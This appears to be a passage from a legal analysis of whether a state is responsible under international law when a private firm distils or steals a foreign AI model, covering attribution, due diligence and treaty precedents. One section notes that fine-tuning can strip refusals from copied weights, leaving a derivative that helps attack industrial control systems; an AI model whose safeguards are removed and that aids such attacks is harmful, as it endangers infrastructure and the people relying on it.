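An order from State B to distill a named model is clearly enough to attribute the distillation to State B. The order does not have to be written, and State B does not have to own F, pay it or supervise the work. A telephone call from a responsible official would be enough if State A could prove the call and show that F acted on it. State A would then face the problem that there is no clear obligation not to distill.

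F's conduct is therefore normally attributable to State B if the state instructed F to obtain a result by copying, but not if a contract only specified the result. The amount of help State B gave is a poor guide to attribution, since a billion-dollar subsidy leaves F's conduct private, while a phone call telling F to copy can make it the state's. This makes sense if the purpose of attribution is to identify whose decision the conduct carried out, rather than to measure how much a government contributed.

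The result favours governments that can get what they want without asking for it. A company that depends on subsidies and licences may copy a foreign model because it guesses, correctly, that officials will be pleased. No one has instructed it, and its conduct is not attributable to the state under Article 8. The judges in *Tadić* worried about this kind of evasion. The International Court of Justice never fully showed that they were wrong to worry, but it decided that holding states responsible for other people's decisions would be worse.

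### Adopting the conduct afterwards

Article 11 applies when a state had no provable part in the conduct at the time but later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The main example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not regard the militants as acting for Iran when they occupied the building and took its staff hostage. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy.

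On 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the deposed Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities repeatedly endorsed this policy and complied with it. The Court held that these authorities' approval of the situation, and their decision to prolong it, turned the militants' continuing occupation of the embassy and detention of the hostages "into acts of that ...".

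Under the Commission's commentary, a state adopts conduct only if it identifies the conduct and clearly and unequivocally makes it its own. Verbal approval or support is not enough, because governments often take sides in disputes without meaning to assume responsibility. A state may adopt conduct by words or actions, and may adopt only part of it. State B could, for example, accept responsibility for F's distillation but not for its false accounts. It could even accept responsibility for conduct that it had tried to prevent and deeply regretted.

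State A could argue that the Court was less demanding, since it used words such as "approval" and "endorsement" in the Tehran case. The judges in *Tadić* also thought that a state could become responsible by publicly endorsing a private person's acts. The Commission answers that these words were sufficient in the context of the embassy. This is persuasive because Iran had gone well beyond praise, having decided to keep the hostages and use them to pressure the United States.

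Israel's role in the capture of Adolf Eichmann is less clear. In May 1960 a group of Israelis seized Eichmann, a chief organiser of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel, which put him on trial. Argentina accused the Israeli government of complicity. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied the charge. According to Crawford, the captors may have been acting on Israel's instructions, but a state's later adoption of private conduct can resolve such doubts. Adoption could therefore help State A if it suspected that F had been given an order but could not prove it.

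Adoption may also apply retroactively. In the *Lighthouses* arbitration of 1956, a tribunal held Greece liable for a breach of a French company's concession. Crete had begun the breach before it became part of Greece, and Greece had then endorsed and continued it. The Commission sees good reason to apply adoption retroactively when it is unequivocal and unqualified. If State B adopted F's copying in that way, it could therefore be responsible from F's first query, not just from the date of the announcement.

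#### Defending the firm and using its model

A government that defends a company in public does not usually adopt the company's conduct as its own. China's commerce ministry, for example, did not make the six companies' distillation China's own by defending them against the American advisory of September 2026. It called the allegations groundless, which is nearly the opposite of accepting responsibility for what they describe. The ministry also commented on distillation in general, but it did not identify any company's campaign and claim it for the state. Governments would find it very hard to protect their companies abroad if every defence made them responsible for what the company had done.

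Using the derivative is not by itself adoption either. If State B's tax office uses F's model to answer letters, State B benefits from the copying, but it has not said or done anything about how F got the model and may not even know. Awarding F's engineers a medal for the copying would be stronger evidence, though a tribunal might still regard the medal only as approval, not adoption. State B would come much closer to the Tehran case if it announced that the stolen weights were now a national asset and that F would keep them until State A lifted its export controls.

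Adoption is also harder to prove for distillation than for the embassy occupation, which was still going on when Iran decided to perpetuate it. Once F has finished training its student model, the querying is over and State B has nothing left to perpetuate. Adoption would then require a clear statement about past conduct, which few governments have any reason to make. If the accounts were still active and State B told F to continue, State A might not need Article 11 for the later queries, because F would be sending them on State B's instructions.

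#### Military use

If State B's army uses the derivative, that use is an act of State B under Article 4. But the army's use does not make F's distillation an act of State B. State A therefore has to find an obligation that the use itself breached, and cannot treat the use and the distillation as one wrong.

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* explains where such an obligation might come from. A state can be responsible for what its forces do with AI on the battlefield. Boutin argues that it can also be responsible earlier, if it develops or buys a system without ensuring that the system complies with the state's international obligations. For example, if State B's army used F's model to select targets, the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants would apply. That rule protects the people under attack, who may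 well live in a third country, and it applies in the same way to a model that State B's own researchers built from scratch.

Many military uses of AI breach no rule. Boutin points out that armed forces can use AI for navigation, satellite images and planning as well as for weapons. The Chinese army unit that distilled GPT-3.5 wanted a model to summarise software code. The United States may have good strategic reasons to object to this, but summarising code does not violate the laws of war. If a private company had distilled GPT-3.5 and sold the resulting model to the unit, the purchase would not have made the distillation China's act.

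### Proposals to loosen attribution

Some lawyers find the effective-control test too strict for cyber operations and have proposed a lower threshold. They argue that governments can easily use private hackers, that the links between them are hard to prove, and that governments benefit under *Nicaragua* from keeping their distance. Scott Shackelford has argued for the overall-control test from *Tadić*. In 2013 Peter Margulies proposed a "virtual control" test, under which a state that had funded or equipped a private group would, broadly, have to show that it was not responsible for the group's cyberattack.

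The legal scholar Luke Chircop went further in 2018 and proposed a due-diligence standard of attribution. Due diligence normally requires a state to take reasonable measures against harm by others, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission. Under Chircop's standard, the private operation itself would also be attributed to the state because of that failure. If F stole weights in Variant 1 and State B had carelessly failed to stop it, the theft would count as State B's act.

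This would matter to State A, because even France and the African Union treat a break-in as a violation of sovereignty only when it is attributable to a state. Under Chircop's standard, a theft by F alone could qualify, without any evidence that an official had spoken to F.

Governments have shown little enthusiasm for changes of this kind. In its 2019 position, in the collection kept by CCDCOE, Estonia wrote that states are responsible for cyber operations by private actors whom they have "supported or controlled". By 2021 its wording was "instructed, directed or controlled", which follows Article 8 and leaves out support. Italy acknowledges that the ordinary rules are difficult to apply in cyberspace but still accepts them. The African Union leaves room for "specific rules of attribution" to emerge later, but it places the burden of proof on the accusing state, which is incompatible with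 Margulies's proposal.

The main objection to Chircop's standard is that it treats carelessness as participation. A government that failed to notice a theft would have committed the same wrong as one that ordered it. State A might then claim compensation for the whole theft from State B, even if State B's only fault was a slow police investigation. State A could also claim the right to take countermeasures in proportion to the theft rather than to State B's much smaller failure. This would increase the risk of escalation between two governments that already distrust each other.

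A looser standard would also give governments a reason to watch private networks more closely, since ignorance would become riskier, and some governments would welcome the excuse. The United States has many of the world's largest technology companies and much of the computing infrastructure that foreign hackers rent, so it would have to defend its precautions each time someone used an American server to attack another country.

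Supporters can reply that victims otherwise have no remedy when a government hides its role well. That is a fair complaint about evidence, but the law can address it without changing who is responsible for what. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed a more liberal use of inference when the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the proof would be. State A could ask a tribunal to draw similar inferences from payments, meeting records and the timing of F's campaign when deciding whether State B had given an order. State B could still explain that evidence.

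These proposals would do little about distillation through an ordinary customer interface. They would make it easier to show that F's queries were State B's act, but as most governments understand sovereignty, it does not forbid a state to send such queries. For stolen weights, Chircop's standard would fill a gap, but it would also hold State B responsible for a theft that it did not commit. If states had a duty to take reasonable precautions against such thefts, State A could instead complain about State B's own failure to take those precautions.

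## The customary duty to prevent harm by private firms

States have a duty to take precautions against some kinds of harm, and the standard of care is *due diligence*. If State B owed this duty and did nothing about Firm F, State A could hold B responsible without proving that any official had ordered, controlled or adopted F's work.

State A would be complaining about State B's own omission. When a ministry, police force or legislature fails to do what international law requires, the failure is attributable to the state, while the distillation or fine-tuning remains F's conduct. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, compared governments' statements on cyber operations and found that some governments present due diligence as an alternative to the ILC Articles when attribution is impossible. They are unconvinced, because the Articles already cover omissions.

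It is harder to show that State B had to act at all. The ILC Articles do not create a duty of due diligence, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, accepts that lawyers conventionally treat it as part of the primary rules. (Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes making it a secondary rule as well, which is similar to Chircop's proposal.) State A therefore has to find a primary rule that required State B to do something about F.

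### The cases behind the duty

One of the oldest cases concerns the *Alabama*, a ship that the private Laird shipyard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials took so long to act that it sailed before they ordered its detention. The *Alabama* went on to capture or sink more than sixty merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva held Britain responsible for its lack of due diligence and rejected the defence that English law gave officials too little power to act. Britain had agreed by treaty that the tribunal should apply a due-diligence rule, which makes the award weaker evidence of custom. The facts of the *Alabama* case are still the closest to F's case, because a private firm made something dangerous and a foreign government complained and supplied evidence.

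In *Trail Smelter* (1941), fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the damage, but the tribunal also had to decide whether the smelter must stop causing it. The tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory, or people or property there, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". It then set limits on the smelter's emissions.

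The general statement of this duty comes from *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, partly on the basis of this duty.

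In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court held that diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators as well as public ones. The case concerned two foreign-owned mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its treaty with Argentina by failing to give notice of the mills in time, but that Argentina had not proved that Uruguay's supervision of the one working mill was inadequate.

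In the 2007 Genocide case, the International Court of Justice described the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, so a state must use all means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. Serbia breached the duty because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, knew of the danger at Srebrenica and did nothing. But Bosnia received no compensation, because it had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

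In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to private companies in its advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that companies' greenhouse gas emissions are not attributable to states. The Court found this irrelevant in paragraph 428 because a state's duties include regulating private actors. What is attributed to the state is its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence", such as not passing the laws needed to limit companies' emissions. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) notes that the Court gave little detail on what those laws must contain.

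State A can cite paragraph 428 to show that State B may be responsible for leaving F unregulated. But the Court had first found that states have a duty to protect the climate system, and it did not mention a duty to protect other countries' AI models.

### Beyond physical and environmental harm

The broadest argument for such a duty starts from *Corfu Channel*, where the Court referred to the "rights of other States" in general, not just to ships or rivers. The arbitrator in *Island of Palmas* (1928) had tied the duty to sovereignty, because a state that claims exclusive control of its territory must protect other states' rights there.

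*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) sets out the case against reading these statements so broadly. Albania had conceded the principle in the famous sentence from *Corfu Channel*, so the parties never argued about it, and the case concerned ships' established right to pass through the strait. *Pulp Mills* concerned a specific rule of environmental law. In the Genocide case, the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from violating international law.

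The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead its work on the question. An abstract of a lecture by Ridings, published by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, raises the question of whether the Court has "opened the door" to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Ridings's first report went to a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2026, with a request for examples of state practice. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned fellow members of the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for all other areas, since some of its elements may not transfer.

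A general duty, if there is one, probably exists only where F's act affects a right of State A. A private firm does not ordinarily violate a state's sovereignty, so it is unclear how F's act could affect that right. France's answer is that a state must stop private operations on its territory that *would* violate another state's sovereignty if the territorial state carried them out itself. Under this test, State A's claim depends on the disputed rules on sovereignty, and its chances in each variant are the same as if State B had ordered F's act.

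#### Commercial loss

State A's best precedent for commercial harm may be *United States v. Arjona* (1887), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law against counterfeiting foreign banknotes in the United States. The harm was economic and came from copying something valuable. The Court reasoned that the law of nations requires each government to use due diligence to prevent wrongs committed in its territory against another nation or its people.

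The comparison has limits. Counterfeiting undermines a country's currency, whereas F undermines a company's lead over its competitors. *Arjona* is also a national court's decision, and in 1929 governments wrote a treaty on counterfeiting instead of relying on custom alone.

There is less historical support for a general duty to protect foreign companies from copying. Until 1891 the United States gave foreign authors no copyright, and American publishers reprinted British novels without permission. British authors objected, but the remedy they wanted was a new American law or a treaty. If custom had already required states to prevent such losses, much of the later treaty law on intellectual property would have been unnecessary. Commercial loss alone is therefore probably not enough to trigger the duty. State A would do better to rely on TRIPS, which gives it a treaty right to protection for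 trade secrets.

#### Models without safeguards

A claim based on the derivative's danger is stronger. Suppose State A's model refuses to help users attack industrial control systems, but F's derivative has the same skill and does not refuse. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from copied weights, and Anthropic has warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If people use the derivative to damage a water plant in State A, the harm is physical and resembles that in the older cases.

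The International Law Commission (2007) made a similar distinction in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles apply to lawful activities whose physical consequences risk significant harm to people, property or the environment, and the commentary excludes harm from economic policy. F's model would still fit awkwardly, because it has no physical effects until somebody misuses it. State B could argue that the attacker caused the harm. State A could reply that the duty has always covered harm by third parties, and that F's release of the model made the attack foreseeable.

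How much a state must do depends on the risk. In its climate opinion, the Court required more care as either the probability or the seriousness of harm increased. A state could therefore have to act at a lower probability of misuse for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons than for one that writes convincing spam.

This argument has drawbacks for State A. If danger triggers the duty, the duty does not depend on whether F copied the model. State B would owe the same care over an equally dangerous model that F had built from scratch, and no special care over a harmless derivative. State A would owe other countries the same duty over its own developers' models. Copying would matter mainly as evidence, because tests on the original could show what the derivative was probably capable of.

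### The dispute over cyber due diligence

Governments have discussed this kind of duty most fully in relation to cyber operations. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts, including Chinese and American members, agreed by consensus on norm 13(c), which says that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts using computers and networks. The experts presented the norm as voluntary and wrote "should" rather than "must". *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the norm to the older principle of due diligence in international law.

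States disagree about whether the norm's content is also binding under international law. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counted more than 25 states that had called due diligence an obligation by 2023, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia, Switzerland and Costa Rica. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took the opposite view, though New Zealand said only that it was "not yet convinced". Canada left the question open.

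The American position on due diligence complicates any American claim over distillation. The United States says it has not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation of due diligence. As a matter of policy, however, it believes that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". President Biden took this approach in 2021 after criminals based in Russia shut down an American fuel pipeline. He said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this".

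The United States could likewise ask China to act on distillation as a political matter. To call China's inaction unlawful under customary international law, it would have to change its legal position and accept the same duty for itself.

Even if the norm were binding, it would not settle State A's claim. The norm covers internationally wrongful acts, so State A would still have to show that F's conduct would be wrongful if a state did it. A claim based on dangerous models has even less support in this debate. Of the states that call cyber due diligence binding, only Norway and Costa Rica also refer to the principle of transboundary harm. However, *Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022) treats due diligence as a bundle of separate obligations and finds good reasons to apply that principle online.

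The prospects for agreement are modest. Digital Watch reports that in UN talks in 2025, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that the negotiating text did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence.

### Knowledge and official complaints

Even if the duty does reach F's derivative, State B breaches it only if State B knew enough to act. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of an unlawful act there.

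Some governments require *actual* knowledge, meaning that officials knew of the activity. New Zealand holds that any binding duty requires this. Others, including the Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland, accept *constructive* knowledge, meaning that the state should have known. The Court applied a form of constructive knowledge to the duty to prevent genocide, which begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.

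A tribunal can also infer actual knowledge from circumstances, such as Albania's watch on the strait, which was so close that nobody could easily have mined it unnoticed. The United States might similarly argue that China supervises its AI companies closely and must therefore have known about the distillation campaigns. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because regulators can examine a finished model without seeing the queries that its developer sent through foreign proxies.

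An official complaint is a simpler way to prove knowledge. A later United Nations expert group explained in a 2021 report that norm 13(c) applies when a state is aware of wrongful activity or "has been notified in good faith". The notified state should acknowledge the complaint and help to establish the facts, but doing so does not mean it accepts that the complaint is true. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) adds that the experts did not require states to monitor all activity on their networks.

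The duty a complaint triggers depends on how specific the complaint is. If State A complains only that "companies in your country are copying our models", State B knows that a practice exists but has no obvious place to start investigating. If State A names F, describes the accounts and asks State B to preserve F's records, State B has a specific inquiry to make, and it counts as knowing about F even if it never opens the letter.

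By this measure, the American complaint at the Chengdu talks in July 2026 probably put China on notice of the practice but not of any particular company's campaign, unless officials gave names that Reuters did not report. The September advisory named six companies. China could fairly object that the agencies published no account records and got some details wrong, but after that date it could hardly claim not to know which companies to ask. Both events came too late for anyone to stop the queries made in 2024 or 2025.

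### Capacity and China's draft export controls

A state also breaches the duty only if it could have done something to help prevent the harm. In the Genocide case, the Court considered how much influence Serbia had over the killers. In the climate opinion, it held that wealthier states with stronger institutions must do more, and that the required care rises as a country develops. A poor country with no AI regulator might satisfy the duty by answering State A's letter and accepting an offer of technical help.

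China could not easily plead a lack of capacity. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The ministries would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

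According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministries' draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, and exempts technology that developers have already made public. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that, since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

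China's proposed revision of its export controls is good evidence that Chinese regulators can define categories of AI technology and make companies report what they do with them. Because export controls concern what leaves the country, the revision does not show that regulators already check where a Chinese model came from. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as part of the commerce ministry's routine work and not aimed at any country.

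An older Chinese rule, in force since August 2023, is closer to F's case. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. The rule does not define lawful sources by reference to American law, and China may well consider answers bought through an API lawful. But if the weights were stolen, Chinese regulators would have a domestic rule to enforce as soon as they received a complaint.

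The exclusion of API access suits China's position on distillation, because China would not treat foreign customers' queries to its own models as technology exports either. The two countries' interests are more alike on stolen weights, because a government that bans exports of a model's core technology has reason to want other governments to act when somebody steals it.

### Reasonable measures

States that accept the duty still disagree about how much it requires. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that a state must take feasible measures to stop an operation but need not search for operations in advance. Others think the duty requires preparation, such as criminal laws, trained investigators and a contact point for foreign governments. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, whether states must legislate or monitor networks is especially controversial,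 partly because authoritarian governments could use a duty to monitor as an excuse for surveillance.

The table applies these ideas to derivatives.

| Measure | Use against a firm like F | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Punish theft of weights, and the use of false identities to get round a provider's ban | Training on answers that F paid for may break no law |
| Investigation after notice | Preserve records, question staff and test the model | State A may withhold evidence to protect its methods |
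| Customer checks by cloud providers | Identify who is renting computing power and keep records | F may own its computers, or need very little computing power |
| Licensing | Require safety tests and a statement of the model's origin before release | The burden falls on every developer, including honest ones |
| Orders to stop distribution | Remove the model from download sites and commercial services | Copies may already be abroad |

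A tribunal would be more likely to require investigation after notice than any other measure, because it demands little of a state and both camps in the cyber debate expect it, one as a legal duty and the other as a matter of policy. The *Alabama* award suggests that State B could not excuse inaction by saying that its police had no power to investigate. A tribunal would be least likely to require licensing. Few countries license AI models before release, so it would be hard to argue that custom already requires it.

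Cloud checks fall somewhere between the two. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract on AI and state due diligence, proposes that governments require cloud companies to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. These duties would depend on how severe the possible harm is and how much control the company has over the customer. The checks seem sensible for large training runs, but they would catch less of the distillation that researchers can do with 10,000 answers and a small set of added weights.

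### Three responses by State B

Suppose F has finished distilling State A's model and now offers the derivative for download. State A sends State B records of 4,000 accounts, opened under false names and linked to F by their payment details. It also sends test results in which the derivative helps attack industrial control systems, a task that the original refuses. State B is a wealthy country with an AI regulator. This example assumes that the duty covers dangers of this kind.

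**State B makes no inquiry.** Its spokesperson calls the complaint slander the next morning, and nobody contacts F. This is the clearest breach, because State B had notice and the means to act but did nothing. It was free to reject State A's evidence after examining it, but it did not examine it.

State A's remedy may still be small. F sent its queries before the complaint, so State B's later failure did not cause the copying. To obtain compensation for later attacks, State A would have to show that an inquiry would probably have kept the derivative away from the attackers. Bosnia failed to prove a similar point. State A could more easily obtain a finding that State B acted unlawfully and must now investigate.

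State B questions F, confirms that the accounts were false and tests the model. It finds that training on the answers broke none of its laws, but it issues a safety order suspending downloads until F restores the model's refusals and shows that they work. F then puts the model back on sale, and State A's developer keeps losing customers to it.

State B has probably met a duty that covers only danger. If the duty also covered commercial loss, State A could argue that State B did too little by letting F sell the copy. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether State A's real complaint is about safety or competition, and governments are tempted to present complaints about competition as complaints about safety.

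A token response would not be enough. Schmid and Erceiş point out that the *Tallinn Manual* treats ineffective measures as an omission when better ones were feasible. If State B's order only told F to add a warning to the download page, State A could fairly call the order inadequate.

**A prompt order that fails.** State B opens an inquiry within days, seizes F's records and orders the model offline. By then, thousands of people have downloaded it, and one of them uses it to shut down a water plant in State A. Although this is the worst outcome of the three, State B is probably not responsible, because it owed reasonable efforts and made them. The answer would change if State A had sent its evidence five months before the release and State B had not acted on it, much as British officials reacted too slowly to the evidence about the *Alabama*.

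### Whether the standard is too vague

A government could reasonably complain that it cannot tell in advance which response the law requires. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) identifies six factors that change the standard, including knowledge, capacity, control over the source of the harm, and the harm's severity. With so many factors, two governments that disagree can each find a reason to think they are right. According to Oyarzábal, the International Law Association ended its study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method that covered every field.

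The usual reply is that courts routinely apply standards like this. Judges in many countries decide whether a driver or a doctor took reasonable care, and the International Court of Justice had little difficulty finding that Iran had failed to protect the American embassy. Judges can also be specific about what such a standard requires. In its 2025 opinion on the climate, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states must make companies disclose emissions and must more closely supervise the companies that create the greatest risks.

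But judges have more expert guidance on medicine and climate change than they would have on AI. Doctors have professional guidelines. On climate change, the Court justified a stringent standard with the findings of a scientific panel that has published assessments since 1990. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI only in 2025, and governments have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous or which safeguards are adequate.

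Vagueness also matters more when no court will hear the case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so each would judge the other's diligence for itself. France and Switzerland hold that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures. If the United States took the same view, it could suspend an obligation to China because it thought a Chinese investigation was too slow, and China could treat the suspension as the first unlawful act. This is a good reason to limit countermeasures to clear failures, such as ignoring a detailed complaint.

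State A can reduce the uncertainty by asking State B to take specific steps, such as preserving F's server logs, testing one named model for one named capability, and replying within thirty days. State B would then know what it was being asked to do, and everyone else could check fairly easily whether it had done it. A general demand that State B stop its companies from distilling State A's models would lead to an argument about the whole of AI policy.

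## Existing treaty clauses that make states answer for private conduct

Governments can use treaties to set clearer rules than customary international law provides. They have done so for several activities in which private people can endanger other countries, such as launching satellites, mining the deep seabed and working with poisons or germs. None of these treaties covers AI models, but they are good evidence of what governments will accept when deciding who answers for a private company's conduct.

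The clauses differ most in what a complaining state must prove. Under the Outer Space Treaty, it may be enough to prove that a company from the other state broke the treaty's rules. The law on seabed mining obliges a state to "ensure" that its companies comply, and the complainant must prove that the state did too little to make them comply. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons mainly oblige states to prohibit certain conduct in their own law, so the complainant must prove that the required law is missing, defective or unenforced.

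### How a treaty displaces the general rules

Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law govern the same matter, a principle known as *lex specialis*. The commentary describes the Articles as residual, meaning that they cover whatever states have not settled for themselves. A treaty can change what counts as a breach, which excuses a state may use and what it owes afterwards. It can also change whose conduct counts as the state's by defining "the State" differently. States cannot use special rules to authorise violations of peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide.

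Under the Commission's test, a special rule displaces the general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. In *Neumeister v. Austria* (1974), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that a specific clause on compensation for unlawful detention did not exclude a general clause on compensation.

A treaty can narrow a state's responsibility for private conduct as well as widen it. Under the Convention against Torture, an act is torture only if an official commits it, instigates it, or gives "consent or acquiescence". The Commission thinks this is probably narrower than the general rules of attribution, but it looks wider in one respect, because officials can acquiesce in private violence without instructing or controlling anyone. If a treaty between States A and B used the same words about derivatives, State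 B could be in breach because its officials knew what Firm F was doing and let it continue, which would not be enough under Article 8.

### Responsibility for private activity in space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised by letting companies operate there but making governments answer for them. Under Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including the activities of "non-governmental entities". They are also responsible for "assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

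Lawyers disagree about how far this responsibility extends. The space lawyer Bin Cheng argued that a state answers for a private company's space activities as if they were its own. On this view, a complainant must show that the activity was a national activity of the other state and that it broke a rule, such as the treaty's duty to have due regard for other states' interests. The complainant need not show that any official ordered the activity or was careless. Others read the whole article in light of its last part and conclude that a state answers only for failing to authorise and supervise private activities.

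Cheng's reading fits the text better. Article VI mentions responsibility for the activities separately from responsibility for assuring that they conform to the treaty, and the narrower reading makes the first phrase nearly redundant. But no international court has decided the point. The treaty also does not define "national activities" or "appropriate State", so it is unclear how Article VI applies when a company from one country launches from another.

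Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible only if some rule has been breached. States added a separate scheme for accidents in the 1972 Liability Convention, which requires no breach. Under it, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless and a company owned the object. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facilities for it.

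China has relied on Article VI against the United States. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that SpaceX's Starlink satellites had twice come so close to the Chinese space station that the station had to move to avoid them. China's note cited the American government's responsibility for non-governmental activities. The United States replied in January 2022 that its Space Command had found no significant probability of a collision, so it had had no reason to send an emergency warning. It did not argue that it had no responsibility for a private company's satellites. The exchange ended without any finding about who was right.

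Jah, who writes about the growing number of satellites in low orbit, takes Article VI to mean that no one will operate in space without authorisation. In a smaller case, the start-up Swarm Technologies evaded the state's controls. The US Federal Communications Commission refused in December 2017 to license the company's four tiny satellites because it doubted that anyone could track them reliably, but Swarm had them launched on an Indian rocket the following month. The regulator investigated and, in December 2018, obtained a $900,000 settlement and a plan to keep the company within the rules.

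On the narrower reading of Article VI, the refusal and the penalty would be strong evidence that the United States had met its duty. On Cheng's reading, they would not excuse it if one of the satellites had violated another state's rights. None of the four hit anything, so no government had reason to test which reading is correct.

### The duty to "ensure" compliance in seabed mining

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority grants contracts to explore for minerals in the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area"). A private company can obtain a contract only if a state sponsors it, and no state is obliged to do so. The company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or its nationals effectively control it, from that state too.

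Nauru, a Pacific island state with fewer than 15,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Nauru worried that an accident could leave it with a bill it could never pay, so in 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask for legal advice. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

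#### What a sponsor must do

Article 139 of the Convention gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that mining activities comply with its rules. The Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct, not of result, so a sponsoring state must "exercise best possible efforts" but does not guarantee that the company will comply. The Chamber saw "ensure" as a middle course between making a state liable for every violation by a private person, which would be unreasonable, and relying only on the rule that private conduct is not the state's, which would be unsatisfactory.

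The sponsor must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The Chamber left the details to each state but set some limits:

- A contract between the sponsor and the company is not enough. Other states could not rely on it, and might not even be able to read it.
- The company's obligations must be enforceable under the sponsor's law. The sponsor may also need machinery for active supervision.
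- The measures must be in force for as long as the company holds its contract, and must cover obligations that continue after exploration ends. The sponsor has to keep them under review.
- Environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's own.

The standard rises with the risk, so mining requires more care than exploration, and exploration more than prospecting. It can also rise as science advances. A sponsor that ignores plausible signs of danger because the evidence is incomplete does not meet the standard.

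A sponsor also has *direct obligations*, which it must meet whatever the company does. They include assisting the Authority, following best environmental practices, and ensuring that victims of pollution can seek compensation in the sponsor's courts. A sponsor cannot excuse a breach of these duties by pointing to its good mining laws.

The Chamber applied the general duty equally to rich and poor sponsoring states. It reasoned that companies from rich countries could otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter supervision, creating sponsoring states "of convenience", like flags of convenience in shipping. It allowed for differences in scientific and technical capability when applying the precautionary approach. Its position is stricter on poor countries than the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which tied the required care more closely to a state's means.

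#### Why good laws free the sponsor from liability

The Convention expressly exempts a sponsor from paying for damage caused by its company if the sponsor has taken all necessary and appropriate measures. The Chamber explained this exemption by distinguishing the company's liability for breaking its contract or the rules from the sponsor's liability for failing in its own duties. Damage caused by the company triggers the sponsor's liability, but the company's conduct is not attributed to the sponsor.

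A claimant who wants compensation from the sponsor under the due-diligence duty must therefore prove four things:

1. The company failed to comply with its obligations.
2. This caused damage.
3. The sponsor failed to make the required efforts.
4. The sponsor's failure caused the damage.

The Chamber would not presume the last of these. It also rejected an argument, made during the proceedings, that sponsors should be strictly liable.

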